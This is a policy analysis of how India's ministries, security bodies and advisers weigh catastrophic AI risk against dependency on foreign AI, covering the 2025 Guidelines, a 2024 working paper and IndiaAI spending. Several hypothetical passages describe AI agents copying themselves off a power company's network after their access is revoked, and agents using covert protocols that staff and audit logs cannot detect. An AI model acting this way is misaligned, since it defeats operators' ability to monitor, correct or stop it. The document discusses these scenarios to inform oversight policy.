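# How India's security and technology establishment reasons about advanced AI risk

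## Who decides on AI in India, and the two dangers at issue

India has no published doctrine on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Policy comes piece by piece from an establishment made up of ministries, security bodies, the armed forces, regulators, scientific advisers and the think tanks close to them. Some members explain their reasoning in public, while others say little.

That policy concerns two dangers. A very capable AI system could cause harm on a national or global scale, and India could come to rely on AI that foreign companies and governments control and can withdraw or reprice. The two call for different remedies, and a country with limited money has to rank them.

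### The security bodies

The Prime Minister's Office sits at the top of AI decision-making in India. In August 2026 Narendra Modi held his third high-level meeting with the secretaries, the civil servants who run the ministries. Thakur (2026), in *PM Modi asks secretaries to break departmental silos*, reported that Modi stressed AI, data sharing and defence innovation and called for more coordination across government.

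The National Security Adviser (NSA) is the Prime Minister's main adviser on security. Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary, gives the post's history in Business Standard's *The case for a national security law* (2026). V P Singh's government set up a National Security Council in 1990, which met once. In November 1998, after that May's nuclear tests, the Vajpayee government announced a new council under the Prime Minister and created the post of NSA. It also merged the old Joint Intelligence Committee into a new National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS). Ajit Doval is the current NSA, and according to ThePrint he also acts as the secretariat's secretary.

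The NSCS deals with AI mostly as a matter of cyber security. The present division of responsibilities dates from 27 September 2024, when the government issued the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) (Three Hundred and Seventy Seventh Amendment)* (2024). The NSCS provides "overall coordination and strategic direction" for cyber security. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles the cyber duties in the Information Technology Act, the Home Ministry handles cyber crime, and the Department of Telecommunications handles the security of telecom networks. None of the four entries mentions AI, so they make no one responsible for an AI danger that is not also a cyber danger, such as help with making a pathogen.

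The amendment was meant to settle old disputes between ministries over jurisdiction. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) describes these disputes under the earlier rules, including reports that the Home Ministry had tried to claim MeitY's cyber-incident agency. It also covers less prominent bodies, including the National Technical Research Organisation, which is modelled on the American National Security Agency and reports directly to India's National Security Adviser. The organisation houses the centre that protects critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems behind services such as banking, power, telecom and health.

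The Defence Ministry has its own cyber agency, as well as laboratories under the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). The most relevant of these laboratories is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, describes the centre's best-publicised product, software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

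Military officers also move between the armed forces and the NSCS. The Week's *Ajit Doval's NSCS has a new military advisor* (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai was appointed the secretariat's military adviser in June. His predecessor had just become Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior military officer.

### The civilian bodies

MeitY leads on AI policy. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI spending programme, and in November 2025 it released the India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines), its fullest policy paper on AI. It is also the parent of the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which collects reports of cyber incidents, issues alerts and advises on repairs. CERT-In has no power to investigate crimes, but it has one strong tool, an April 2022 direction that requires organisations to report incidents within six hours of detecting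 them.

Three other offices matter. The Principal Scientific Adviser is the government's senior adviser on science. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote the 2018 national AI strategy, which was mostly about farming, health, education and other social uses. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sets cybersecurity rules for banks and in December 2024 announced a committee to write a framework for the responsible use of AI in finance.

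Since April 2026 an inter-ministerial group has been responsible for coordinating this work. The Guidelines had proposed it as the AI Governance Group. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a two-page office memorandum, established it under the longer name. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government.

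The membership tells a good deal about the purpose. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, chairs the group, with his junior minister as vice chair. The other eight are:

- the Principal Scientific Adviser
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog
- the secretaries of telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY itself
- one representative of the NSCS

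The ministries of Defence, Home Affairs and External Affairs have no seat on AIGEG, and neither does the Reserve Bank. So one unnamed official represents the whole security apparatus, while economists have two seats. An expert committee advises AIGEG, and its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

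Early on, officials told Aryan (2026), for *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that they expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies operating in India. They also expected it to steer funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months.

### How close the think tanks stand

Much of the public argument about AI and security comes from think tanks, some closer to the state than others. The Defence Ministry funds the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, and the Defence Minister is its president. Doval was the founding director of the Vivekananda International Foundation. The Observer Research Foundation grew with funding from the Reliance business group and holds its annual Raisina Dialogue with the Ministry of External Affairs. Carnegie India is the Indian centre of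 the American Carnegie Endowment. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru is private, though a former military adviser in the NSCS has led its strategic studies.

An author at a ministry-funded institute probably knows what worries officials, but has reasons not to embarrass them. An author at a private institute can write more freely but may know less about what worries officials, and neither author can commit the government to anything.

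Retired officials also disagree with one another. *India's strategic blind spots* (Mehta, 2026) describes a seminar in Delhi at which a retired service chief, an army commander, two defence secretaries and a foreign secretary contradicted one another on basic questions. An article by a former official is good evidence that people close to power are discussing an idea and can do so openly. Showing that the idea is policy requires a budget line or an order.

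### The two dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a national or global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control.

Misuse is the easiest of these to picture in India. Ransomware attacks hit the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading public hospital, in 2022 and 2023. Those attacks were serious, but they affected one institution. Bharadwaj notes that India made 18.3 billion digital payments in March 2025. It would be a catastrophe in the sense meant here if a frontier model let a small group find unknown flaws in the payment network, the power grid and a hundred hospitals, and exploit them all in one week, faster than engineers could fix them. IAPS's *After Mythos*,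 an American policy paper named after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, describes cyber capability as the present problem and biological threats as likely to follow unless developers add safeguards.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a power company might give an AI agent full access to its network for maintenance. The agent could then copy itself to outside servers and keep issuing commands after the engineers revoke its access.

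Military uses of AI also carry risks. ISAS (2026), a South Asia institute in Singapore, points out that AI in early-warning systems speeds up intelligence processing but also shortens the time for decisions and adds risks of escalation. Between nuclear-armed neighbours, that is a catastrophic risk, whether or not it is classed as an AI safety issue.

Dependency is reliance on foreign chips, models or services that another state or company can cut off or set the terms for. In June 2026 Tech Policy Press published an essay in its *National Security* pages on whether the US government had set an export precedent for AI by blocking Mythos. An Indian bank that had built its fraud checks on a blocked model would lose them immediately, whatever the US government's reasons. Some Indian writers call this colonial dependency, because India sends data and money abroad and buys back finished technology.

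Two Indian policy aims address this second danger. Strategic autonomy is the foreign-policy aim of keeping India's choices free of any one power or alliance. Sovereign AI means models, data and computing that India can build, run and control itself. In older technologies, India's capabilities fall well short of these aims. At the Delhi seminar, Admiral Arun Prakash, a former navy chief, complained that India still imports jet engines from the United States and Russia, nearly four decades after it began a programme to make its own.

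A measure against one danger can easily be mistaken for a measure against the other. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Such a rule would limit what a foreign supplier could switch off. It might also keep the most powerful models out of weapons factories, which people worried about loss of control would welcome. But an Indian model can also fail, leak or fall into the wrong hands, and owning it does not by itself prevent that.

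### Why silence proves little

Governments usually rank the dangers they face in a national security strategy, but India has never released one. ThePrint's *What's a National Security Strategy* lists the attempts to write it. The military's joint staff submitted a draft in 2007, but the Cabinet's security committee did not approve it. A committee under Doval began work in 2018 but produced no final text. The NSCS consulted ministries again in 2023 and 2024. According to Mehta, three veterans of the system, including Saran, say at least six drafts are lying unused with Doval.

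People in Delhi disagree about whether this matters. General Anil Chauhan argued in a book, while he was Chief of Defence Staff, that India has a strategy in its policies, processes and organisations and lacks only the document. He had earlier told an audience that a written version was on its way. Anshuman Tripathi agrees with him in Business Standard's *Who needs a national security strategy?* (2026), arguing that the United Kingdom is accepted as having a constitution even though it never wrote one down in a single text. He notes that India published one chapter in 2026, a framework for defence diplomacy called Raksha. Saran and others reply that a written strategy would bring discipline and accountability, but both sides agree that there is no full text to read.

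The gap extends to cyber security. A task force formed in 2019, with members from fourteen agencies and ministries, drafted a National Cyber Security Strategy, but the government had still not released it when Bharadwaj wrote in September 2025.

The Right to Information Act of 2005 lets citizens demand government records, but it exempts a list of security bodies. The list, which ICAI's *Schedule Second* reproduces, includes the NSCS, DRDO and the National Technical Research Organisation. DRDO states on its website that it need not disclose anything except on allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The government added CERT-In to the list in November 2023. The Wire reported that when an activist asked for the papers behind that decision, the government refused to release them.

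Public silence about a danger is therefore stronger evidence for some bodies than for others. Outsiders would not expect to see an NSCS plan for a runaway AI system, so the lack of a public one is almost no evidence that none exists. MeitY, however, publishes guidelines, defends budgets and answers to a parliamentary committee. If a danger never appears in the resulting documents, the ministry probably does not rank it high.

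Even MeitY's views on AI risk can be hard to determine. Vaishnaw announced on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper on AI would come out within a month. It did not, and on 6 December Hindustan Times reported the ministry's explanation in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials are clearly following frontier AI, but the delay doesn't show which harm they have in mind.

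### One test for every kind of evidence

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Policy papers give reasons, but they are easy to write. Budgets show spending priorities but leave out secret spending. Statutes and rules bind people, though their drafters may have been thinking of older problems. Only part of military doctrine is public. India signs summit declarations, but other countries help write them. Conduct under pressure, such as when a dangerous new model appears, is harder to fake than any text, but one episode can have many explanations. Advisers' writing has the limits already described.

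The same three questions apply to all of them:

1. Does the source name catastrophic harm from AI, in those words or in plain equivalents?
2. Does it propose a measure against that harm?
3. Does it assign money or authority to that measure?

For other dangers, the Indian state has identified the threat, adopted a measure against it and given someone the authority to carry it out, so it is reasonable to expect the same for AI. In December 2020, a Cabinet committee approved a security directive to address the danger of compromised telecom equipment in the supply chain. The directive required networks to connect only products from trusted sources. It gave the national cybersecurity coordinator, an official in the National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS), the authority to decide which vendors qualify, and the telecom department rewrote its licences to match.

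The memorandum that created AIGEG does less well. One of the group's tasks is to study "the emerging risks of AI", along with regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments. This gives the group authority to study AI risks, but the phrase could cover almost anything, and the memorandum names no catastrophic harm or measure against one. Job losses get much more careful treatment in the same two pages. The group must assess the effects on the labour market in advance, prepare transition plans, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", partly by whether workers can adjust. On unemployment, the memorandum meets the first two parts of the test and assigns the work to a senior group.

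The test can err in both directions. To be a good host, India might sign a declaration that names catastrophe and then do nothing more. A measure can also help against a catastrophe that its drafters never considered. For example, CERT-In's six-hour rule dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but it would be useful in the first hours of an AI-driven attack on the grid. A fail means that a source gives no evidence of deliberate preparation, not that India would be defenceless.

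## What official policy papers say about catastrophic AI risk

NITI Aayog wrote India's first AI policy papers, which were mainly about unfair or unreliable treatment of people, not catastrophic harm on a national scale. They therefore barely go beyond the first question of the three-part test. The 2018 strategy treated the risks of AI mainly as matters of privacy, bias and unexplained decisions. In 2021 NITI Aayog published two papers on responsible AI, one setting out principles such as safety, equality and accountability, and the other suggesting ways to apply them. A 2022 paper applied the principles to facial recognition.

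### The Economic Advisory Council's working paper

Runaway AI first appeared in the official literature in January 2024, when the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister published a working paper by Sanjeev Sanyal, one of its members, and two consultants. In *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) warned of systems that improve themselves repeatedly until people can neither understand nor control them. They also warned of attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons. They added that a system could do great harm without being hostile, since one told to eliminate cancer might do so by killing the patients.

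The paper does not rank runaway AI as its top concern. Its summary moves straight on to "other more substantiated concerns", including systemic breakdowns and loss of privacy. The paper still meets the first part of the test, which requires only that a source name catastrophic harm in plain terms.

Sanyal and colleagues' main argument is that AI is a complex adaptive system, so nobody can predict what it will do by studying its parts. Ant colonies, cities and stock markets are also complex adaptive systems. Their many parts act on one another and keep adjusting, and a small change in one place can have a very large effect in another. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition program that a second program designs by trying out billions of adjustments. If the second program develops in an unexpected way, the face-recognition program changes drastically.

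"A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 working paper from the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, concludes that regulators can't sort AI systems by risk in advance, as European law requires. It considers American self-regulation and Britain's light-touch approach too weak, and argues that Chinese bureaucratic control can itself fail disastrously, citing what it calls the likely laboratory origin of Covid-19. It recommends that regulators set limits that hold however AI systems behave within them.

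That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A safety inspector can know that boilers are more dangerous than kettles without knowing which boiler will burst. Sanyal and colleagues need this kind of ranking themselves, because they want several people to approve "high-risk actions" and want sectors and apps sorted by risk level. Unpredictability does support the weaker claim that a low risk rating doesn't guarantee safety and that even systems that look harmless need some limits.

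They propose five safeguards:

1. Guardrails and partitions. Engineers would set technical limits for each system and keep AI away from decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. They would also wall AI systems off from one another, whatever their apparent risk, as foresters cut firebreaks.
2. Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints. People could halt or redirect a system at chosen points, and a high-risk action would need the consent of several qualified people.
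3. Transparency. Developers would put core algorithms under open licences, publish factsheets on training data and known limits, and undergo regular audits. They would have to disclose extreme outcomes.
4. Accountability. The law would settle in advance who pays when a system fails, and operators would report failures in a standard form.
5. A specialist regulator. It would have a broad mandate, monitor systems in real time and keep a national registry of algorithms. A separate registry could record unforeseen behaviour.

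This is modelled on the stock market. According to Business Standard's *Need Sebi-like regulatory model for artificial intelligence*, Sanyal had told a news agency in November 2023 that the AI regulator could work like SEBI, India's securities regulator, with manual overrides like the market's circuit breakers. A circuit breaker stops trading when an index moves too far. But Sanyal and colleagues concede that recursive self-improvement has no parallel in capital markets. This is a large concession, because traders have to wait when an exchange closes, while an AI system that has already copied itself to other servers can keep running.

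Some of the safeguards can also worsen the dangers that prompted them. Open licences let outside experts inspect an algorithm, but they let anyone else use it too, including people who want help with a pathogen.

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer whom the authors had thanked in the paper, responded the next month in *CAS Regulations for AI*, published in Mint. He liked the general idea and the proposed expert regulator. He thought partitions "virtually impossible to implement" because developers build AI in layers and many products share the lower ones. For much the same reason, he doubted that anyone could trace an outcome to a single firm or person. He argued that machines already work too fast for humans to supervise, and that requiring explanations often makes them perform worse. He would rather have a program that reads X-rays accurately than one that can explain its readings.

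Matthan conceded that engineers could still isolate core systems such as weapons and power grids, though they would have to build them from scratch and give up much of the benefit of existing AI. His objection therefore rules out requiring partitions for every chatbot and photo app, but it leaves room for a narrower, expensive version limited to core systems, where a failure could be catastrophic.

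The working paper meets the first two parts of the test but not the third. It carries a notice that neither the Council nor the government endorses its facts or opinions, and it did not give anyone funding or authority.

### How the draft became the Guidelines

Carnegie India (2024) described several competing views inside the establishment, with MeitY favouring a "light touch approach" and Sanyal among those who wanted earlier intervention. One official suggested that the idea for a much-criticised March 2024 advisory on AI came from another agency, not MeitY.

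Work on MeitY's AI governance guidelines began before Sanyal's paper appeared. On 9 November 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser to develop a regulatory framework for AI. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, headed the subcommittee that wrote the draft, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by USISPF, a business lobby. MeitY published the draft for comment in January 2025. Comments were first due by 27 January, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), but IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, gives 27 February as the closing date. More than 2,500 submissions came in.

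In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee to review the comments and write the final text. Ravindran chaired this one too, and Matthan joined it. The committee produced *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), announced in November.

The draft and the final text both rely on coordination across government and propose an inter-ministerial body to provide it, but they differ in their priorities. The draft said "Regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm", which Storyboard18 used as its headline. According to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, the draft drew largely on the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. For the final version, the committee adapted seven principles that a Reserve Bank committee had written for the financial sector in August 2025,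 one of which puts innovation ahead of restraint. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it didn't want anyone to think the text would hold back AI adoption.

The committee's membership fits this emphasis. Its members came from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission, the telecom department, NITI Aayog, IIT Madras, a law firm and a software-industry think tank. None came from the NSCS, the armed forces or the Home Ministry.

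### The seven principles

The committee calls its principles sutras, and means them to apply in every sector:

- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, people will not adopt AI.
- People First: people should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- Fairness and Equity: AI should promote inclusion and avoid discrimination.
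- Accountability: responsibility depends on a firm's function, the risk of harm and the care it has taken.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where that is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies and give early warning, and should not waste resources.

The "Innovation over Restraint" principle is milder than its name suggests. It favors responsible innovation only when other things are equal, so it doesn't apply when a regulator knows that one option is much more dangerous than another.

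This tie-breaking principle is a problem when nobody knows how dangerous something is, because a regulator who counts an unknown risk as no risk will see a tie and favour going ahead. That may be tolerable in banking, where the principle comes from, because a failed experiment usually loses money that somebody can repay. The committee extended the principle to all sectors without asking whether it suits irreparable harms.

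### The six risks and the passage on loss of control

The committee sorts the risks of AI into six categories.

| Category | What the committee includes |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned data or models, hostile inputs to critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | A hiring decision based on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Use of personal data without consent |
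| Systemic risks | Disruption of the AI supply chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

The committee's six risk categories cover both of the dangers that concern Indian policy. Dependency falls under systemic risks, and catastrophe could fall under malicious use, loss of control or national security. But biological weapons don't appear in any of the six, though Sanyal and colleagues had mentioned engineered pathogens nearly two years earlier. The committee also uses the language of policing to describe the effects of losing control, calling them a threat to public order.

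The committee gives a stronger warning outside the list, under the heading of foresight. It says advanced AI systems "may create covert protocols", or work together in ways that amplify security threats, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control". A covert protocol is a way for AI systems to exchange messages that people can't read or don't notice. For example, a power company's AI purchasing agent might deal with a supplier's agent thousands of times a day, and the two might settle into a shorthand that saves time but looks like noise to the staff. If they began using it to arrange something harmful, an engineer reading the logs would see nothing wrong.

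To guard against loss of control, the committee says people should be able to check and override an AI system's output at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for human review, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. This exception partly addresses Matthan's complaint about human oversight. The committee also says operators in critical sectors should test and monitor their systems regularly, keep audit trails and report problems.

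These measures are sensible for ordinary malfunctions but less suited to agents using a covert protocol. An audit trail would preserve the agents' messages without revealing what they mean, and human reviewers can stop only what they recognise as dangerous. A circuit breaker needs a measurement to trigger it. Stock exchanges use an index, but there is no agreed measure for detecting when agents start to conspire. Defending against this would require tests designed to catch hidden cooperation and people with the skill to run them.

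The committee does recommend that India "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure. The Guidelines therefore pass the first two parts of the test, if "public order and safety" counts as naming a catastrophe. They fail the third because none of the short-, medium- or long-term tasks in the action plan at the end of the document is about loss of control. The tools the committee calls for in the short term are for reducing bias, protecting privacy and detecting deepfakes.

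The government also did not give the job to the security ministries. The committee had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair the new AI Governance Group and that the Home Ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs and the Reserve Bank have seats, but AIGEG leaves out all three. The committee also wanted national security experts on the panel that advises the group.

Official summaries also tend to omit loss of control. The committee's own ten-point overview does not list it among the risks. In December 2025 a release from the Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI risk. It also stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", which overstates their effect, because they have no legal force and forbid nothing. A fuller summary in February, the Press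 Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), included loss of control but left out the covert protocols.

### Why the committee saw no need for an AI law

The committee found that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It reasoned that existing statutes already cover many AI harms and that regulators should enforce them predictably and on time. It wanted targeted amendments where there were gaps. For example, the Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its definition of an intermediary covers telecom companies and cyber cafes but does not make clear whether it includes a system that generates its own content. In 2026, the government began to reconsider whether a separate law was needed.

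An annex lists the laws that cover seven harms: sexual videos of children, impersonation by deepfake, training on personal data without consent, misleading advertisements, copyright infringement, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring. The committee's argument is convincing for these harms, because a court can punish the offender or compensate the victim afterwards.

No entry in the annex deals with a system that escapes human control or helps someone attack the power grid. Existing law is of some use in these cases, since CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule and the protections for critical infrastructure both apply to AI systems in those networks. But these rules mostly bind the organisation that runs the network. They don't require the developer of a frontier model, who may be in California or Hangzhou, to test it before release. The annex therefore supports the finding only for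 everyday harms.

### The evidence-of-harm rule

The central rule of the Guidelines is that India should assess AI risk based on "empirical evidence of harm". The committee advises regulators to prioritize cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being".

The evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents. It would draw on local databases that regulators and other authorised bodies could keep in a common format. Companies and individuals would report problems without threat of penalties, and organisations would be granted confidentiality. The committee also wants the system to hold classified intelligence on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and to help protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. Analysts would look for patterns, which policymakers would use to adjust the rules.

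This is a good method for frequent harms. Suppose the database receives 6,000 reports in a year of fraudsters using a cloned voice to ask a victim's relatives for money. Analysts find that most of the payments went through newly opened accounts. The regulator orders banks to delay large first payments to such accounts, and the next year reports fall to 2,000. If they hadn't fallen, the regulator would have tried something else. The early victims have lost money, some a great deal, but the country has learned how to protect other people.

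If somebody used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it, the database would have no entry for this kind of incident until the pathogen was already spreading, too late for the evidence to help prevent the catastrophe.

A clean record before that day is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of such a release is the same every year and ten years pass without one, the record is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an annual chance of up to 26 per cent. Lowering that ceiling to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without an incident. Even these figures are too favourable to the method, because they assume a constant chance and AI models change every few months.

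Sanyal and colleagues make much of this criticism in their paper, though they wrote it before the Guidelines existed and aimed it at European-style risk assessment. If small changes in AI can have huge and unforeseeable effects, past incidents are a poor guide to the next one, and the limits have to be in place before an incident happens.

Still, there are good arguments for the committee's rule. Indian regulators have few staff, and requiring them to guard against every imaginable disaster would leave them less time for the frauds and deepfakes that hurt people now. Also, a ministry that may regulate imagined harms can regulate almost anything, and large companies can use frightening stories to push for rules that burden smaller rivals.

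Most of the objection would therefore disappear if the committee's framework accepted evidence of dangerous capability alongside evidence of harm. A laboratory test showing that a model can guide an untrained person through the steps of making a pathogen would be empirical evidence, even though nobody had been hurt.

The Guidelines do not settle whether the incident database should include near misses. The body of the text borrows the OECD's definition, under which an incident must lead to a specific harm. The glossary defines an incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". A power company would report an AI agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed under the glossary's definition, but might not have to under the OECD's, because the attempt did no damage. Near misses of this kind are the best warning of a catastrophe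 that the database could give.

Elsewhere the committee reasons about harm without waiting for incidents. It wants a review of the law against prenatal sex selection because someone could misuse AI models that read medical scans to learn the sex of a foetus, though it cites no case of this. India's long experience of sex selection helped the committee anticipate this new method, but there is no comparable history of loss of control to draw on.

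The committee also discusses what to do when an AI system causes harm despite reasonable precautions. It notes the Reserve Bank committee's advice to tolerate "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance, and adds that the rule of law is paramount and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm. Tolerance is a fair policy on fines for a bank that makes an honest mistake with a new credit model, but it would be a bad policy for the control rooms of power grids, where a first failure can be very large.

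### What the committee offers for harms without a record

The committee knew that incident reports cover only past events, so it recommends horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new dangers), scenario planning and simulation exercises. It also expects to make some voluntary measures binding later.

A simulation exercise could do much of what the database can't, because it can cover events that have never happened. In one afternoon, and at very little cost, CERT-In, the power ministry, a grid operator and the NSCS could rehearse the case of an AI agent that keeps issuing commands after engineers have revoked its access. They would find out who may order a shutdown, whether the operator can run the grid by hand, and whom to call at a foreign AI company at night.

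But the committee wants these exercises only "as the ecosystem in India matures", and its action plan lists horizon scanning and scenario planning as long-term tasks. The incident database comes earlier, with groundwork in the short term and operation in the medium term. For catastrophic risks, this order should be reversed, because horizon scanning needs only a few capable people and no new infrastructure, and it is the only item in the plan designed for events with no prior record.

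The committee puts voluntary measures first because it fears that heavy rules would hurt a young industry. Firms would adopt codes, standards and self-certification, and the government would reward them with public recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. The voluntary measures would also show which rules work. Regulators could make some of the measures compulsory "as the industry matures". The committee gives only a loose timeline, writing that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" within 9 to 12 months.

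The maturity of Indian industry is a reasonable trigger for rules on labelling or complaints, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. A foreign frontier model can become capable of attacking Indian hospitals while most Indian AI companies are still small, and a regulator watching those companies would see no reason to act. A trigger for catastrophic risk would have to depend on what models can do, such as a test result above an agreed level. The committee proposes no such trigger, though it leaves room for new laws in the long term as risks and capabilities emerge.

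### The Economic Survey

The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26, published in January 2026, is more explicit about catastrophe than the Guidelines, which came out two months earlier. The Chief Economic Adviser's staff prepare the Survey each year before the budget. Its AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, is mostly about jobs, data and the cost of computing, but it introduces the section on safety with the words "Lastly, and most importantly".

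The economists' main example is biological. They consider the cheap gene-editing kits already sold to hobbyists a low danger on their own. AI models that generate genetic sequences and guide the editing would raise the danger, they argue, because a motivated person with enough computing power and no formal training "could, in principle, engineer pathogens with malicious intent". They infer this risk from what the models could do, without any incident to point to.

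The economists propose more than the committee did. They say developers should evaluate safety continuously. They would make publishing the results a "non-negotiable condition", because outside assessments by AI Lab Watch found that large companies hide their reasoning and offer no proof of the safeguards they claim. They also say India's safety institute should have people try to break models and should test them against dangerous scenarios. They suggest doing this jointly with the British or American institutes, which would give India access to shared computing. They also ask for protection for whistle-blowers, because insiders may be the only people who know of a hazard.

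In the chapter, the economists reserve their strictest limits for predictive policing, facial recognition, inferring emotions and scoring people by their behaviour. They agree with the committee on timing, saying India should build "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last", and they want existing regulators to oversee AI without a single AI law. They also say safety can't be left until after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with leaving binding measures until last.

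They also rank the dangers, at least implicitly. In their conclusion, they call passive consumption of AI, where India would only use what others build and on others' terms, "the riskiest position of all". They do not compare the risk from pathogens with other dangers in this way.

The Survey estimates the probability of a global economic collapse that has not happened, but gives no estimate for the AI-made pathogen. It sets out three scenarios for the world economy in 2026 and gives the worst a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. In that scenario, a "systemic shock cascade", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Economic Survey Flags Growth Amid Global Uncertainty*, could do more economic damage than the 2008 crisis. NDTV's *'Worse Than 2008'* describes the scenario as a combination of technological overreach, geopolitical escalation and financial stress, with the boom in AI infrastructure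 as a possible source.

The Survey meets two parts of the three-part test, since it names a catastrophic harm and proposes measures against it, but it is advice and confers no powers. Three months after the Survey proposed an AI Economic Council to protect workers, MeitY issued an order that wrote nearly the same scheme into AIGEG's duties on the labour market. The order included none of the Survey's proposals on pathogens or published safety tests.

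## What the IndiaAI Mission spends its money on

The IndiaAI Mission puts most of its money into chips, models and startups, and about 0.2% into safety. The Cabinet approved the programme on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate then. *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, published on the Prime Minister's website, PMINDIA, gave the purpose as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India".

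### How the government divided the total

In December 2024 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked how the IndiaAI Mission's money would be split. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied with *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), which gives a figure for each of the mission's seven parts, which officials call pillars.

| Pillar | What it pays for | Crore rupees | Share |
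|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised use of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | Tools for health, farming and other public uses | 689.05 | 6.6% |
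| Datasets Platform | Public data in a form AI can use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety research, tools and checklists | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Running costs | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Mission allocated 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million) to its safety pillar and five times as much to overheads. Rajya Sabha (2025) records from the following February give the same split, as does a later answer in Hindi from the Parliament of India, which renames the Innovation Centre's line "foundation models".

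MeitY lists the IndiaAI Safety Institute among the Mission's targets, along with the tools and checklists. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that the pillar had 13 research projects, on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfakes. So the government assigns money to AI safety, but for work on the everyday harms that its policy papers focus on. Neither the budget split nor the targets explicitly covers pathogens, attacks on the power grid or loss of control over AI.

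### How little of it MeitY has spent

The IndiaAI Mission has been slow to spend its approved total. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the yearly figures in March 2026, when it examined MeitY's budget.

| Financial year (April to March) | First budget, crore | Revised budget, crore | Spent, crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
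| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December |
| 2026-27 | 1,000.00 | | |

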